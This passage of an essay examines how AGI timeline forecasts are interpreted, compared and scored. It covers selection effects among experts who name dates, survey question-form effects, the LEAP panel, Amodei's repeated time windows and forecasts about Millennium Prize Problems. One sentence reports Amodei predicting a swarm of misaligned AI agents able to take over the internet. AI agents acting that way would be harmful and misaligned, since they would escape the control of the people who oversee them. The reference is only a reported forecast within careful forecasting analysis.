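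A model can have high precision and still miss many relevant statements. In the prediction-market study, two people who hadn't seen the model's labels checked 303 items, and both accepted nearly all of its finds. But the sample came from sentences the model had flagged, so the check can't measure how many others it missed. A program that reliably recognises "AGI by 2028" but overlooks "sooner than I believed" would make experts seem more specific about AGI's arrival than they are.

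Grading is now cheap enough that people do it without such checks. In *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, Karpathy (2025) had GPT-5.1 grade the foresight of forum comments from December 2015. This took 930 queries, about an hour and $58, and he reports no comparison with human graders. dschnurr (2025) built a system that extracts and grades every prediction on the *All-In* podcast, and found that most of the hosts did little better than a coin flip. Judging that result requires a measure of difficulty, which Arb's comparison had, because being right half the time is impressive only if the predictions are hard.

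The closest parallel to inferring a timeline from an expert's words is a study of baseball fans. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) gave a model fans' written comments on a game and asked it to guess the score out of ten that each fan had given. Across three runs, 87 percent of its guesses were identical, which shows that the model was consistent but not that it was accurate. The guesses closely followed the day-to-day averages, yet the model predicted a 5 for one fan who had given a 10, because people write about what stands out to them, which may be a detail such as parking.

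*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a more cautious tool that extracts a claim only when confidence in the interpretation is high. Applied to AGI statements, this rule would prevent some invented dates but also discard many of the vague remarks a coder wants to include.

Nobody seems to have measured how well language models code statements about AGI timelines. The baseball study suggests that researchers could take statements from experts who gave both words and a number, remove the number, and ask the model to guess it. Erdil's "plausible" would be a good first test, since he put it at around 30 percent.

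## How gaps in the record distort comparisons

Comparisons across people, groups and years can mislead even if coders read every statement correctly. A model that could recover the 30 percent behind Erdil's "plausible" would still have nothing to code for an expert who never mentions when AGI will arrive. It also could not determine whether two experts who both said "three years" meant the same event.

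### The experts who name no date

If people who state a date hold different views from those who don't, the stated dates misrepresent the group. This is a selection effect. Suppose a field has ten experts with these median dates for AGI.

| Expert's median | Number of experts | Number who name a date in public |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years away | 3 | 3 |
| 8 years away | 2 | 1 |
| 25 years away | 5 | 1 |
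| **Median of the column** | **16.5 years** | **3 years** |

When the ten medians are sorted, the fifth and sixth are 8 and 25 years, so the true group median is 16.5 years. The published dates are 3, 3, 3, 8 and 25 years away, so their median is 3. The two medians differ even though nobody lied or miscoded a statement. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. If a thousand experts had the same habits, 500 would speak and the published median would still be 3 years.

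A coder could correct the error if she knew how often each kind of expert speaks. Here half of the middle group and a fifth of the last group speak, so she could count the 8 twice and the 25 five times, which gives a median of 16.5 again. But if she wrongly guessed that half of the last group speaks, she would count the 25 only twice and get a median of 8.

Suppose she makes no guess about the five silent experts. If they all think AGI is about to arrive, the group median is 1.5 years, halfway between 0 and 3. If they all expect it more than 25 years from now, the median is halfway between 25 years and the earliest of their dates, which could be 30 years, 3,000 years or never. The data alone therefore set no upper limit on the median. If a sixth expert said 25 years, the median could be no later than that, whatever the remaining four thought.

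In general, if a share r of a large group answers, and r is more than half, the true median lies between two percentiles of the published answers:

(r − ½) ÷ r and ½ ÷ r

If 80 percent of a group of experts answer, the median for the whole group lies between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of the answers received. If 60 percent answer, it lies between roughly the 17th and 83rd. These bounds are hard to apply to public statements about AGI because there is no agreed list of the experts who could have spoken, so the response rate is unknown.

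The published dates do set a minimum for how many experts have short timelines. At least three of the ten expect AGI in about three years, whatever the five who gave no date believe. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by five groups, argues that a minority of this size is enough to act on. If 30 percent of experts said your aeroplane was going to explode, you would not ignore them because the other 70 percent disagreed. Someone who read only the published dates would overestimate the size of the minority, though, because three of the five experts who gave dates belong to it.

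### Public statements and surveys

Researchers can check whether this happens by comparing public statements with surveys, which also reach people who would not have volunteered a date. AI Impacts did this with its edited version of the MIRI list. It matched seven surveys with public statements from similar kinds of people and compared the medians. AGI-09 and AI@50 were conferences, FHI is Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the other surveys are named after the people who ran them.

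| Survey | Main participants | Median minPY of similar people's statements | Survey median | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel | AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | +11 |
| Kruel | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | −2 |
| AGI-09 | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2040 | +7 |
| FHI | AGI researchers and others | 2033–2062 | 2050 | In range |
| Klein | Futurists and others | 2030–2062 | 2050 | In range |
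| AI@50 | AI researchers and others | 2051–2062 | 2056 | In range |
| Bainbridge | Others | 2062 | 2085 | +23 |

AI Impacts concluded that surveys give dates "on the order of a decade" later than public statements. It had expected a gap in this direction because people with exciting views or strong agendas are more likely to volunteer their views. But only three of the seven surveys gave clearly later dates. The average difference is almost ten years for the four surveys where the difference is a single number. If we use the midpoints of the ranges for the other three, the average over all seven is about six years.

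The largest difference is also the least certain. AI Impacts used 2062 for the "others" in this comparison, but its table of group medians gives 2101 for their statements since 2000, based on six people. It doesn't explain why the dates differ. With 2101, the date from Bainbridge's survey would be 16 years earlier than the date from the statements instead of 23 years later, and the four numerical differences would average zero.

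Two other problems probably make the gap look smaller than it is. A minPY is the latest year the speaker's median could be, so some speakers had earlier medians than the table suggests, while survey respondents often gave their actual medians. Kruel's interviews also appear in both datasets, which makes their results more similar. AI Impacts called the results a ballpark estimate. The results give some reason to think that public statements tend to give early dates, but they don't justify correcting a published median by adding ten years.

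### Whether those who speak know more

People who name early dates may also be better informed. 80,000 Hours points out that the heads of AI companies know most about the next generation of models, and says they have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic. The wider field has expected progress to be slower than it was. In 2022, AI researchers expected AI to write simple Python code by about 2027. In 2023, they changed the date to 2025, although AI could arguably already do it.

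This is a good reply to someone who wants to know when AGI will arrive, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what experts think. The ten experts' median is 16.5 years, no matter how little the silent ones know.

It is also unclear how much extra weight the speakers deserve. If each of the five speakers in the example counts twice as much as each silent expert, the weighted median is 8 years. To bring it down to 3, each speaker would have to count more than five times as much. Seeing an unreleased model might justify that weight for a forecast about the following year, but it is less useful for judging whether later obstacles will take three years or twenty-five to overcome.

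The recent record is also weaker evidence than it seems. AI improved faster after 2022 than most researchers expected, so people who tend to predict fast progress looked right about many things at once. Their correct predictions are closer to one success than to many independent ones. 80,000 Hours guesses that progress will be slower than company heads expect, "but maybe only by a few years".

### A 25 percent date for company leaders

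Groups are also hard to compare because they define AGI differently and make their forecasts in different years. 80,000 Hours compared five groups by the year by which each gave AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving.

| Group | Date of forecasts | 25 percent chance by | What counts as AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders | January 2025 | 2026 | "Unclear definition" |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | About 2032 | AI does all tasks better than humans |
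| Metaculus forecasters | January 2025 | 2027 | Four conditions, including robotic manipulation |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 2047 | Same as Metaculus |
| Samotsvety | 2023 | About 2029 | Same as Metaculus |

(Superforecasters are people with excellent records of forecasting political questions.) Company leaders rarely give probabilities, though the first row looks as precise as the others. In the accompanying text, 80,000 Hours reports only that these leaders expect AGI in two to five years, which in January 2025 meant 2027 to 2030. It doesn't explain how it turned that range into a 25 percent chance by 2026. An analyst could derive a date from the range in several ways.

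| Reading of "two to five years" in January 2025 | 25 percent date |
|---|---|
| The median is 3.5 years, with the same chance in every year | June 2026 |
| A quarter of the probability falls before the range and a quarter after it | January 2027 |
| The median is 3.5 years, with a gamma curve of shape 4 | Mid-2027 |
| A tenth falls before the range, a tenth after it, and the rest evenly inside | July 2027 |
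| All of it falls evenly inside the range | October 2027 |

The second reading fits best, since January 2027 is also the end of 2026. The figure could instead mean that a quarter of the leaders had medians of 2026 or earlier. It would then measure how much the leaders differed rather than how likely any of them thought AGI was by that date. 80,000 Hours gives more detail about Samotsvety's date, which it inferred from a probability of roughly 28 percent by 2030.

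Whichever method 80,000 Hours used, the result doesn't refer to a clearly defined event. By December 2026 Brockman had said that AGI was here, while Hassabis still thought it was at least two years away. Whether the event to which the leaders gave a 25 percent chance happened therefore depends on which leader's judgment readers use.

Differing definitions also make it hard to compare the other rows with the leaders' row. 80,000 Hours thinks the Metaculus definition is too strict because it requires robotics, but also too lax because a system could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs. So we don't know whether a better definition would move the Metaculus date earlier or later. The researchers' row depends on which survey answer is used. In the same survey, researchers put the chance of AI being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033 at only 5 percent, and that ability may be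 closer to what company leaders have in mind.

Three of the groups share a definition, yet their dates span twenty years. This is partly because the superforecasters answered before the release of ChatGPT, and many people shortened their timelines afterwards. But this can't explain the whole gap between the superforecasters and Metaculus. According to Epoch AI's review, the Metaculus median was already 2039 in October 2022. That same year, the superforecasters put even a 25 percent chance of AGI at a much later date. Metaculus and Samotsvety attract people who are interested in AI. Their dates may differ because they know more about AI or because they joined already expecting a lot from it, and the table doesn't show which.

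### Amodei's "two to three years"

Comparing one person's statements over time avoids differences between people, but the person may change what they are forecasting. Dario Amodei, for example, has often used the same time window. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023, he said that AI that seems "like a generally well educated human" in an hour's conversation could arrive in two or three years. In January 2025, as Windows Central reported, he gave two to three years for AI that is better than almost all humans at almost everything. His later forecasts are mostly about what he calls "powerful AI", or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

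| Said in | Event | Time frame | In calendar dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Seems like an educated human for an hour | "Two or three years" | August 2025 to August 2026 |
| January 2025 | Better than almost all humans at almost everything | Two to three years | January 2027 to January 2028 |
| February 2025 | Country of geniuses | "Possibly by 2026 or 2027", almost certainly by 2030 | 2026 to 2030 |
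| January 2026 | Country of geniuses | As little as one to two years, or considerably longer | January 2027 or later |
| February 2026 | Country of geniuses | One to two years, "maybe one to three" | February 2027 to February 2029 |
| June 2026 | Country of geniuses | Likely if current trends continue for "a year or two longer" | June 2027 to June 2028 |

Amodei made his first two statements 17 months apart, and the window he predicted also moved 17 months later. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum found this suspicious and compared him with Elon Musk, who had said almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully autonomous driving was about a year away. Cody Fenwick replied that Amodei had been talking about different things: conversing like an educated person and doing original research, which is harder.

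Amodei distinguished between "well educated" and "highly intelligent" in the 2023 interview, though the critic saw no real difference. He said that a model might pass the conversation test and still be unable to take over most AI research or seriously change the economy. His definition of powerful AI, which he repeated in January 2026, is far more demanding. Such a system would outdo Nobel Prize winners, work alone for weeks, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In early 2026 his interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, told him that the 2023 forecast had been right, though Patel had expected a system like the one forecast to automate much more office work. So the move from 2023 to 2025 looks like a change of target after a forecast that largely came true.

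A remark Amodei made in 2023 partly supports the critic. He listed several other thresholds, including AI taking over research, and said he suspected that they would "all come within a few years". If "a few" meant three, he suspected that the harder thresholds would be reached by August 2026.

### The same target at a later date

The four most recent statements are easier to compare because they share a target. The start of the window moved from 2026 to early 2027 and then to June 2027. That suggests his expected date slipped by about a year, although he hedged the first statement with "possibly" and the last was conditional. According to A Letter a Day's transcript, the moderator at Davos in January 2026 asked whether he stood by "2026 or 2027", leaving out the "possibly". He answered that he didn't think it would be "that far off".

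The much larger apparent shift in his probabilities is probably misleading. In February 2025 he thought powerful AI would "almost certainly" arrive by 2030. A year later, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *We are near the end of the exponential*, he gave it a 90 percent chance of arriving within ten years. A coder who reads "almost certainly" as at least 90 percent would conclude that his 90 percent date had moved from 2030 to 2036. But he also said in the interview that he had "very high conviction" about the next few years. He mentioned ten years because Patel had asked why he expected AGI in one year and not in ten. Later in the interview he repeated the ten-year forecast at "99%, 95%".

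The probability for the window he gave in 2023 is also uncertain. He said "it could be 50-50" about 15 minutes after his comment about an educated human, when he and Patel had been discussing whether AI could help people carry out biological attacks. He was referring to "all these statements", so the figure may describe the danger of misuse rather than the arrival of human-level AI.

Amodei's most recent essays are harder still to code. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer. He gave a window of 6 to 12 months, but for a different event, a swarm of misaligned AI agents capable of taking over the internet. He also called for companies to slow down. If they do, powerful AI could arrive later than he forecast even if he judged the technology correctly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he wrote that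 AI "is surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain", which gives no date or clear threshold.

### What a repeated window can mean

To tell whether a speaker has changed their forecast or is forecasting a different event, a coder should convert each time window into calendar dates and compare only statements about the same event. If the dates have moved, the forecast has changed, assuming the speaker gave the event a similar probability both times.

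Such a change need not be a mistake. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving in any year in which it hasn't yet arrived. Her median is always 3.1 years away, so she can honestly say "about three years" every January. AI Impacts makes this point about the similar waits that people predicted before and after 2000. Forecasts whose predicted wait never shrinks suggest that people are ignoring new information, though some reasonable distributions look the same after time has passed. But on the forecaster's own figures, there was only an 11 percent chance that AGI wouldn't arrive within ten years, so after a decade of saying "three years" she should suspect that 20 percent is too high.

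A repeated window may also be loose speech. One sign is that the speaker uses it for unrelated events. In August 2023 Amodei gave two to three years both for the educated human and for AI that could help with biological attacks. In February 2026 he gave one or two years for AI that does a programmer's whole job, for AI that learns on the job, and for the country of geniuses. Perhaps he expected them all at about the same time, as he had said of other thresholds in 2023. But the phrase may just mean "soon, though not this year", in which case a shift of a few months in the calendar dates means nothing.

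Hassabis's window is easier to interpret because it shrank. Hunt (2026), in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*, gives his earlier window, used in June, as three to five years. By October, the near end had moved eight months earlier and the far end twenty months earlier. Repeating the June window out of habit would have moved both ends four months later, so habit can't explain the change. An easier definition of AGI could, but Kanchwala reports that Hassabis still requires human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities.

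The published median can also move when no expert has changed their mind. Suppose that at first only three of the ten experts, one from each group, give a date. Their estimates are 3, 8 and 25 years, so the published median is 8. If the other two experts with a median of 3 years then publish theirs, the published median drops to 3. Journalists could easily report that experts had shortened their timelines by five years. FutureSearch's tracker largely avoids this problem because it compares each forecaster's new forecast with their earlier ones.

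### Forecasts that nobody can score

Sarma and colleagues point out that the field lacks resolved forecasts, which makes it hard to judge experts by their track records. Vague statements make the shortage worse because a Brier score needs a probability and a clear outcome. If someone says that an event "could" happen, the grader has to choose the probability, and the score depends on that choice. Across the range of 2 to 56 percent on Tetlock's slide, the score is between 0.39 and 1.92 if the event happens, where 2 is the worst possible, and between almost 0 and 0.63 if it doesn't.

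Track records cover only people who made specific predictions. The anonymous website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) logs what it calls the loudest public predictions. By August 2026 it had settled five of its twelve predictions and marked one correct. That 20 percent comes from bold claims with early deadlines, so it is a poor guide to how accurate AI experts are in general.

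Even for these claims, the grader had to fill in missing details. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The Ledger marked this as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose by 17 percent between 2014 and 2023. But Hinton had predicted how well AI would perform, and hospitals might keep hiring radiologists even if AI read scans better. Two AI models independently checked the verdict and agreed, but their agreement shows only that the verdict follows from the chosen test.

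The Ledger also counts Amodei's forecast about 90 percent of code as a miss. Amodei said in February 2026 that it had come true at Anthropic and some other places, and that people had mistaken it for a forecast that 90 percent of programmers would lose their jobs. The only forecast the Ledger counts as a success is that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it credits to Yudkowsky. He had bet on that outcome against Christiano, but the bet, like his bet with Caplan, doesn't show how likely he thought the outcome was.

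Short forecasts are also overrepresented among failures because their deadlines pass sooner. In a hypothetical example adapted from AI Impacts, the same number of people predict AGI in 10 years, in 20 years and in 30 years in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000. By the end of 2010, all three sets of 10-year forecasts have failed, but only two of the 20-year sets and one of the 30-year sets have. The 10-year forecasts are therefore half of the failures but only a third of all the forecasts. Until everyone agrees that AGI has arrived, a forecast with an early date can be marked wrong but not right, while a forecast of "distant" can't be marked wrong because it has no deadline.

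## Asking experts directly in surveys and panels

Most forecasts that can't be scored come from interviews and essays, where experts choose their own words. Surveys and standing panels address this by asking experts for dates and probabilities, and some of the events they forecast have already happened. But changing the form of a question can move the answer by decades, and in one report the researchers misdescribed what they had asked.

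### A survey of 2,778 AI researchers

In October 2023 AI Impacts ran what it believed was the largest survey of AI researchers up to then. Grace and colleagues listed about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues and found working email addresses for 18,459. Of these, 2,778 answered, a response rate of 15 percent. The results came out in a journal two years later, but they record what researchers believed in 2023, before any of today's leading models existed.

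The earlier bounds on a group's true median require more than half of the group to respond, so they don't help with a response rate this low. The team tried to limit the selection effect in other ways. The invitations described the topic only vaguely, so that people with strong views on AI's future would have no special reason to take part. In a pilot, offering researchers $50 raised the response rate substantially compared with offering nothing, so the team extended the offer to everyone. Most of the groups the team compared responded at similar rates.

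Only 7.6 percent of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. This suggests that enthusiasts didn't dominate the sample, but it is also a reason to trust the answers less, because few respondents had given the question much thought beforehand.

### A year for a probability, or a probability for a year

The survey asked about dates in two ways and randomly assigned each respondent to one. Half estimated how many years it would take for the probability of the event to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The other half estimated the probability that the event would happen within fixed numbers of years, which were 10, 20 and 40 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

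Respondents who gave years reached a 50 percent chance of HLMI 17 years after 2023, in 2040, while those who gave probabilities reached it after 34 years, in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had found a difference in the same direction. If people had a settled probability distribution for when HLMI would arrive, both forms of the question would produce about the same curve.

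The survey's best-known result is that the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier in a single year, from 2060 to 2047. That is less than the 17-year gap between answers to the two forms of the question. The shift is still real, because both surveys used both forms, and even the longer wait in 2023 was shorter than the combined wait of 37 years in 2022. But a reader who compares the answer to "when will AGI be as likely as not?" in one interview with "how likely is AGI by 2040?" in another could easily mistake an effect of the question's form for a difference of opinion.

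### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The survey also defined the target in two ways. HLMI arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and both concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

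The 50 percent date was 2047 for HLMI, which covers all tasks, and 2116 for FAOL, which covers all occupations. The gap was more than sixty years in the two earlier surveys as well. This is surprising because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ so much, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. And before the FAOL question, respondents had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job first may well lead people to give a later date for all jobs.

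The survey also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level ability their own area had covered since they began working in it. Extending that pace into the future gave a third estimate, with a median of 19 years, much closer to the answer for HLMI than to the one for FAOL.

Neither 2047 nor 2116 is the researchers' "real" view. Anyone who quotes one of them should give the question with it.

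### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who answer new questions every month. The panel includes much-cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. They spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explain their answers in writing. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

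LEAP's questions are preferably ones that can be checked, and most state in advance which data will settle them and who will decide if the data are missing. These rules can exclude an event that seems to count. In the ninth survey, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the suspension did not settle the question, because the models had already been released. A pundit who had made the vaguer prediction that governments would "soon step in" could have claimed to be right.

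Experts also gave a range for many quantities, so Murphy and colleagues could separate disagreement between experts from each expert's uncertainty about their own forecast. Disagreement made up about 51 percent of the total variation, and uncertainty 49 percent. A chart with one date per expert leaves out each expert's own uncertainty.

The panel's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers mostly gave similar forecasts. The median expert expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies had predicted. So the company heads' early dates don't seem typical of people who work in the industry, at least those on the panel.

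### Whether AGI comes, and when

LEAP's eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a definition with two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, judged by how people performed in 2025. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. (A footnote to the same article describes the target as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks, which is a higher standard.)

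The panel estimated how likely it is that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in which year this will happen if it does. A person who thinks AGI may never come can therefore say so in the first answer and still give a date in the second.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that the panel will agree before 2100. Assuming the panel does agree, the median forecast year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median year of 2047.

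To get the overall chance by a given year, we multiply the two answers.

| Year | Chance by then, if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance therefore reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s, about seven years after the date most readers will remember. The article's heading omits the condition and gives the median forecast as AGI "by 2050". The multiplication is approximate because it combines the medians of two answers, and the expert who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other.

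LEAP and the earlier survey used different definitions and different respondents, so the change from 2047 to 2050 doesn't show that experts have moved their dates slightly later. LEAP's AGI is in some ways much easier to achieve than HLMI, since it leaves out physical work and may cost five times as much as a person, which should have made the date earlier. But LEAP also requires a product on sale and the agreement of a majority of the panel, while HLMI only needs to be feasible. The two dates alone can't show how much each of these differences matters.

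### Forecasts that events overtook

The same survey asked experts to forecast the "time horizon" of AI models, a measure published by the evaluation group METR. It is the length of software task a model can complete at a given success rate (80 percent in LEAP's question), measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated the time horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

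In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. The 27-hour figure is based on a 50 percent success rate and a newer set of tasks, so it can't be compared directly with LEAP's forecasts. But if the 80 percent horizon has also doubled every 3.6 months since May, it passed eight hours in about October 2026. The median expert had forecast that it would reach eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028.

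This looks bad for the panel's speed forecasts, but it is weaker evidence about the panel's date for AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally good at forecasting AI's results for 2025. The article explains that someone can have long timelines because she thinks benchmarks measure little of what matters, and it names this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. Two people who differ in this way could agree on every test score for years and still give dates for AGI that are decades apart.

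### The disputed scenario question

LEAP's first survey described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels of prize-winning quality, outperforms every freelance programmer, and shortens years of research to months or less. The white paper of November 2025 first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 percent chance and the slow one 28 percent.

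The survey asked experts "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match. The experts were therefore forecasting vote shares, but the paper presented their answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. Predicting that a candidate will get 55 percent of the vote is likewise different from giving the candidate a 55 percent chance of winning.

The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, distinguishes three questions that the paper had mixed up:

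- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The main text answered the first, a footnote described the second, and the survey had asked the third. In titotal's example, an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23 percent chance. She also thinks that the panel will choose "rapid" with 90 percent probability if progress is rapid and 20 percent if it isn't. Her answer to the second question should then be

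0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36 percent

If we instead read the 90 and 20 percent as shares of the panel, her expected share is also 36 percent, although 20 percent is the more likely result. The better number to write down depends on how the survey scores her, and under the squared-error rule that LEAP used, she should write 36 percent.

We can also work backwards from an expert's answer to her own probability of rapid progress. If she held the same view of the panel, answered the question as asked and wrote 23 percent, her own probability would be only about 4 percent. If she expected the whole panel to recognise the truth, it would be 23 percent. The survey doesn't show which view of the panel she held.

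It is also unclear which question the experts thought they were answering. The text ran to three and a half pages, nearly all of it about the scenarios, and one superforecaster said afterwards that he had misread it. If the researchers confused the three questions, many respondents probably did too. The institute corrected the paper, which now says the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the question accurately, but it can't correct the answers of experts who misread the question.

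The institute asked in this way so that the forecasts could be scored. In 2030 people may still disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count a vote. Ezra Karger, a co-author, added that a stubborn expert who will call any future "rapid" can still give useful information about what colleagues will say. He also pointed out that the paper's five main findings rest on other evidence as well, and titotal agrees that the error, in one question out of 18, doesn't invalidate the rest. Still, that question was the closest to what most readers want to know. titotal suggests first asking experts for their own probability, then adding a question about the panel that can be scored.

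The critic who first noticed the problem also objected that the slow scenario, the lowest option, already included household robots that make coffee and load a dishwasher. The correction doesn't address this objection. Metaculus forecasters didn't expect such robots until mid-2032. Respondents who saw the scenario labelled "slow" may have adjusted their idea of normal progress. The critic put the chance of such abilities by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand. Given METR's latest figures, the programming part of the scenario now looks modest, but the robots may not.

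### Scoring the Millennium Prize forecasts

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In 2025, when six were still open, LEAP's experts estimated the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median estimate for 2040 was 60 percent. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81 percent, and another quarter gave less than 30 percent.

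AI solved two of them within about a year. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow (Scientific American, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). Willison quotes OpenAI's account that the agents found the solution about 88 hours after they started. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude, and the community that maintains the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof.

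If we count the 2040 question as a "yes", we can give each answer a Brier score, where lower is better and a coin flip scores 0.5.

| Forecast for 2040 | Score |
|---|---|
| 81% (upper quartile) | 0.07 |
| 60% (median) | 0.32 |
| 30% (lower quartile) | 0.98 |

Researchers cannot make such a table for "AI could soon make great discoveries". They can also check the experts' written reasons. One mathematician on the panel wrote that current AI seemed unable to do this kind of creative work. Others said that it would take entirely new architectures. An optimistic expert cited Demis Hassabis's remark in January 2025 that Google DeepMind was close to solving one of the problems and that we would see it in "the next year or year and a half". Hassabis's estimate was off by two months, and a different company solved the problem.

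The exact wording matters most for the 2027 deadline. The question resolves as "Yes" only if there are "credible reports" from the Clay Mathematics Institute that AI, or people with substantial help from AI, have found a solution. Under its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2018), Clay won't consider a solution until at least two years after its publication in a suitable outlet. For the Navier–Stokes proof, that would be September 2028 at the earliest, even if a journal had published it on the day it was announced. Clay could presumably report that a solution exists before it considers a prize. If it doesn't, the 2027 question will resolve as "No" even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026.

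Murphy and colleagues report that many experts with low forecasts mentioned the two-year rule and considered 2027 and 2030 almost impossible for that reason alone. Two experts who gave 2 percent for 2027, one because she knew the rule and the other because he thought AI was hopeless at mathematics, may both get a nearly perfect score. A precise question makes a forecast easy to score, but the score then measures how well people accounted for the question's detailed rules as well as how well they predicted the technology.

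Other forecasters answered similar questions with different fine print.

| Source | What had to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP, 2025 | AI solves a problem or substantially assists, and Clay reports it | 60% by 2040 |
| Play-money market, July 2025 | AI solves a problem | 55% in 2025–2029, another 35% by 2049 |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | AI solves a problem independently, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | 26.5% before 2030, median December 2035 |

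The market *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* was the most accurate about the date. The Metaculus page *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had the latest information but also the strictest terms. Only 17 people had made a forecast there, and they may have doubted the journals more than the AI.

The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel twenty years before it solved a long-standing problem in mathematics. AI solved such a problem in 2026 but could not write a bestselling novel in 2006, so the predicted gap was wrong.

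### Numbers that respondents may not hold

The main objection to surveys of this kind is that people asked for a number will give one, even if they had no estimate beforehand. AI Impacts' results support this objection, since people with settled beliefs wouldn't put HLMI 17 years away in one form and 34 in another. The team also discarded 555 answers from 206 people that could not reflect anyone's beliefs, because the probability that AI had reached a milestone fell over time. Respondents who wrote "never" presumably meant it, but the team entered this as 100 million years.

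The problem also affects estimates of risk. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated the risk of human extinction from AI. The graduates' answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on whether the question included examples of other unlikely events.

Averaging over thousands of people removes errors that point in different directions, but not an error caused by the question, which pushes everyone the same way. A larger sample can even make the skewed result look more trustworthy. Respondents' views had not moved closer together in the 2023 survey, but it had a narrower margin of error than its predecessor because nearly four times as many people took part.

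Some evidence suggests that respondents don't just invent their answers on the spot. In 2025 LEAP asked how important AI will be by 2040 on a six-level scale, where electricity is an 8 and the Industrial Revolution a 9. It repeated the question nine months later, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 74 percent of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, and the experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06. Invented answers would probably vary more. But one point is the difference between electricity and the Industrial Revolution, so this is a lenient test.

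The objection also applies to statements in words, since an expert who says "soon" may have no more settled a view than one who writes "17 years". But inconsistencies are easier to see in numbers. Nobody would have discovered the gap between 17 and 34 years if the survey had let people answer "in the coming decades". A better survey could ask each person both forms of the question, show them where their answers conflict and let them revise. AI Impacts gave each respondent only one form throughout, to avoid confusion.

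### Bets

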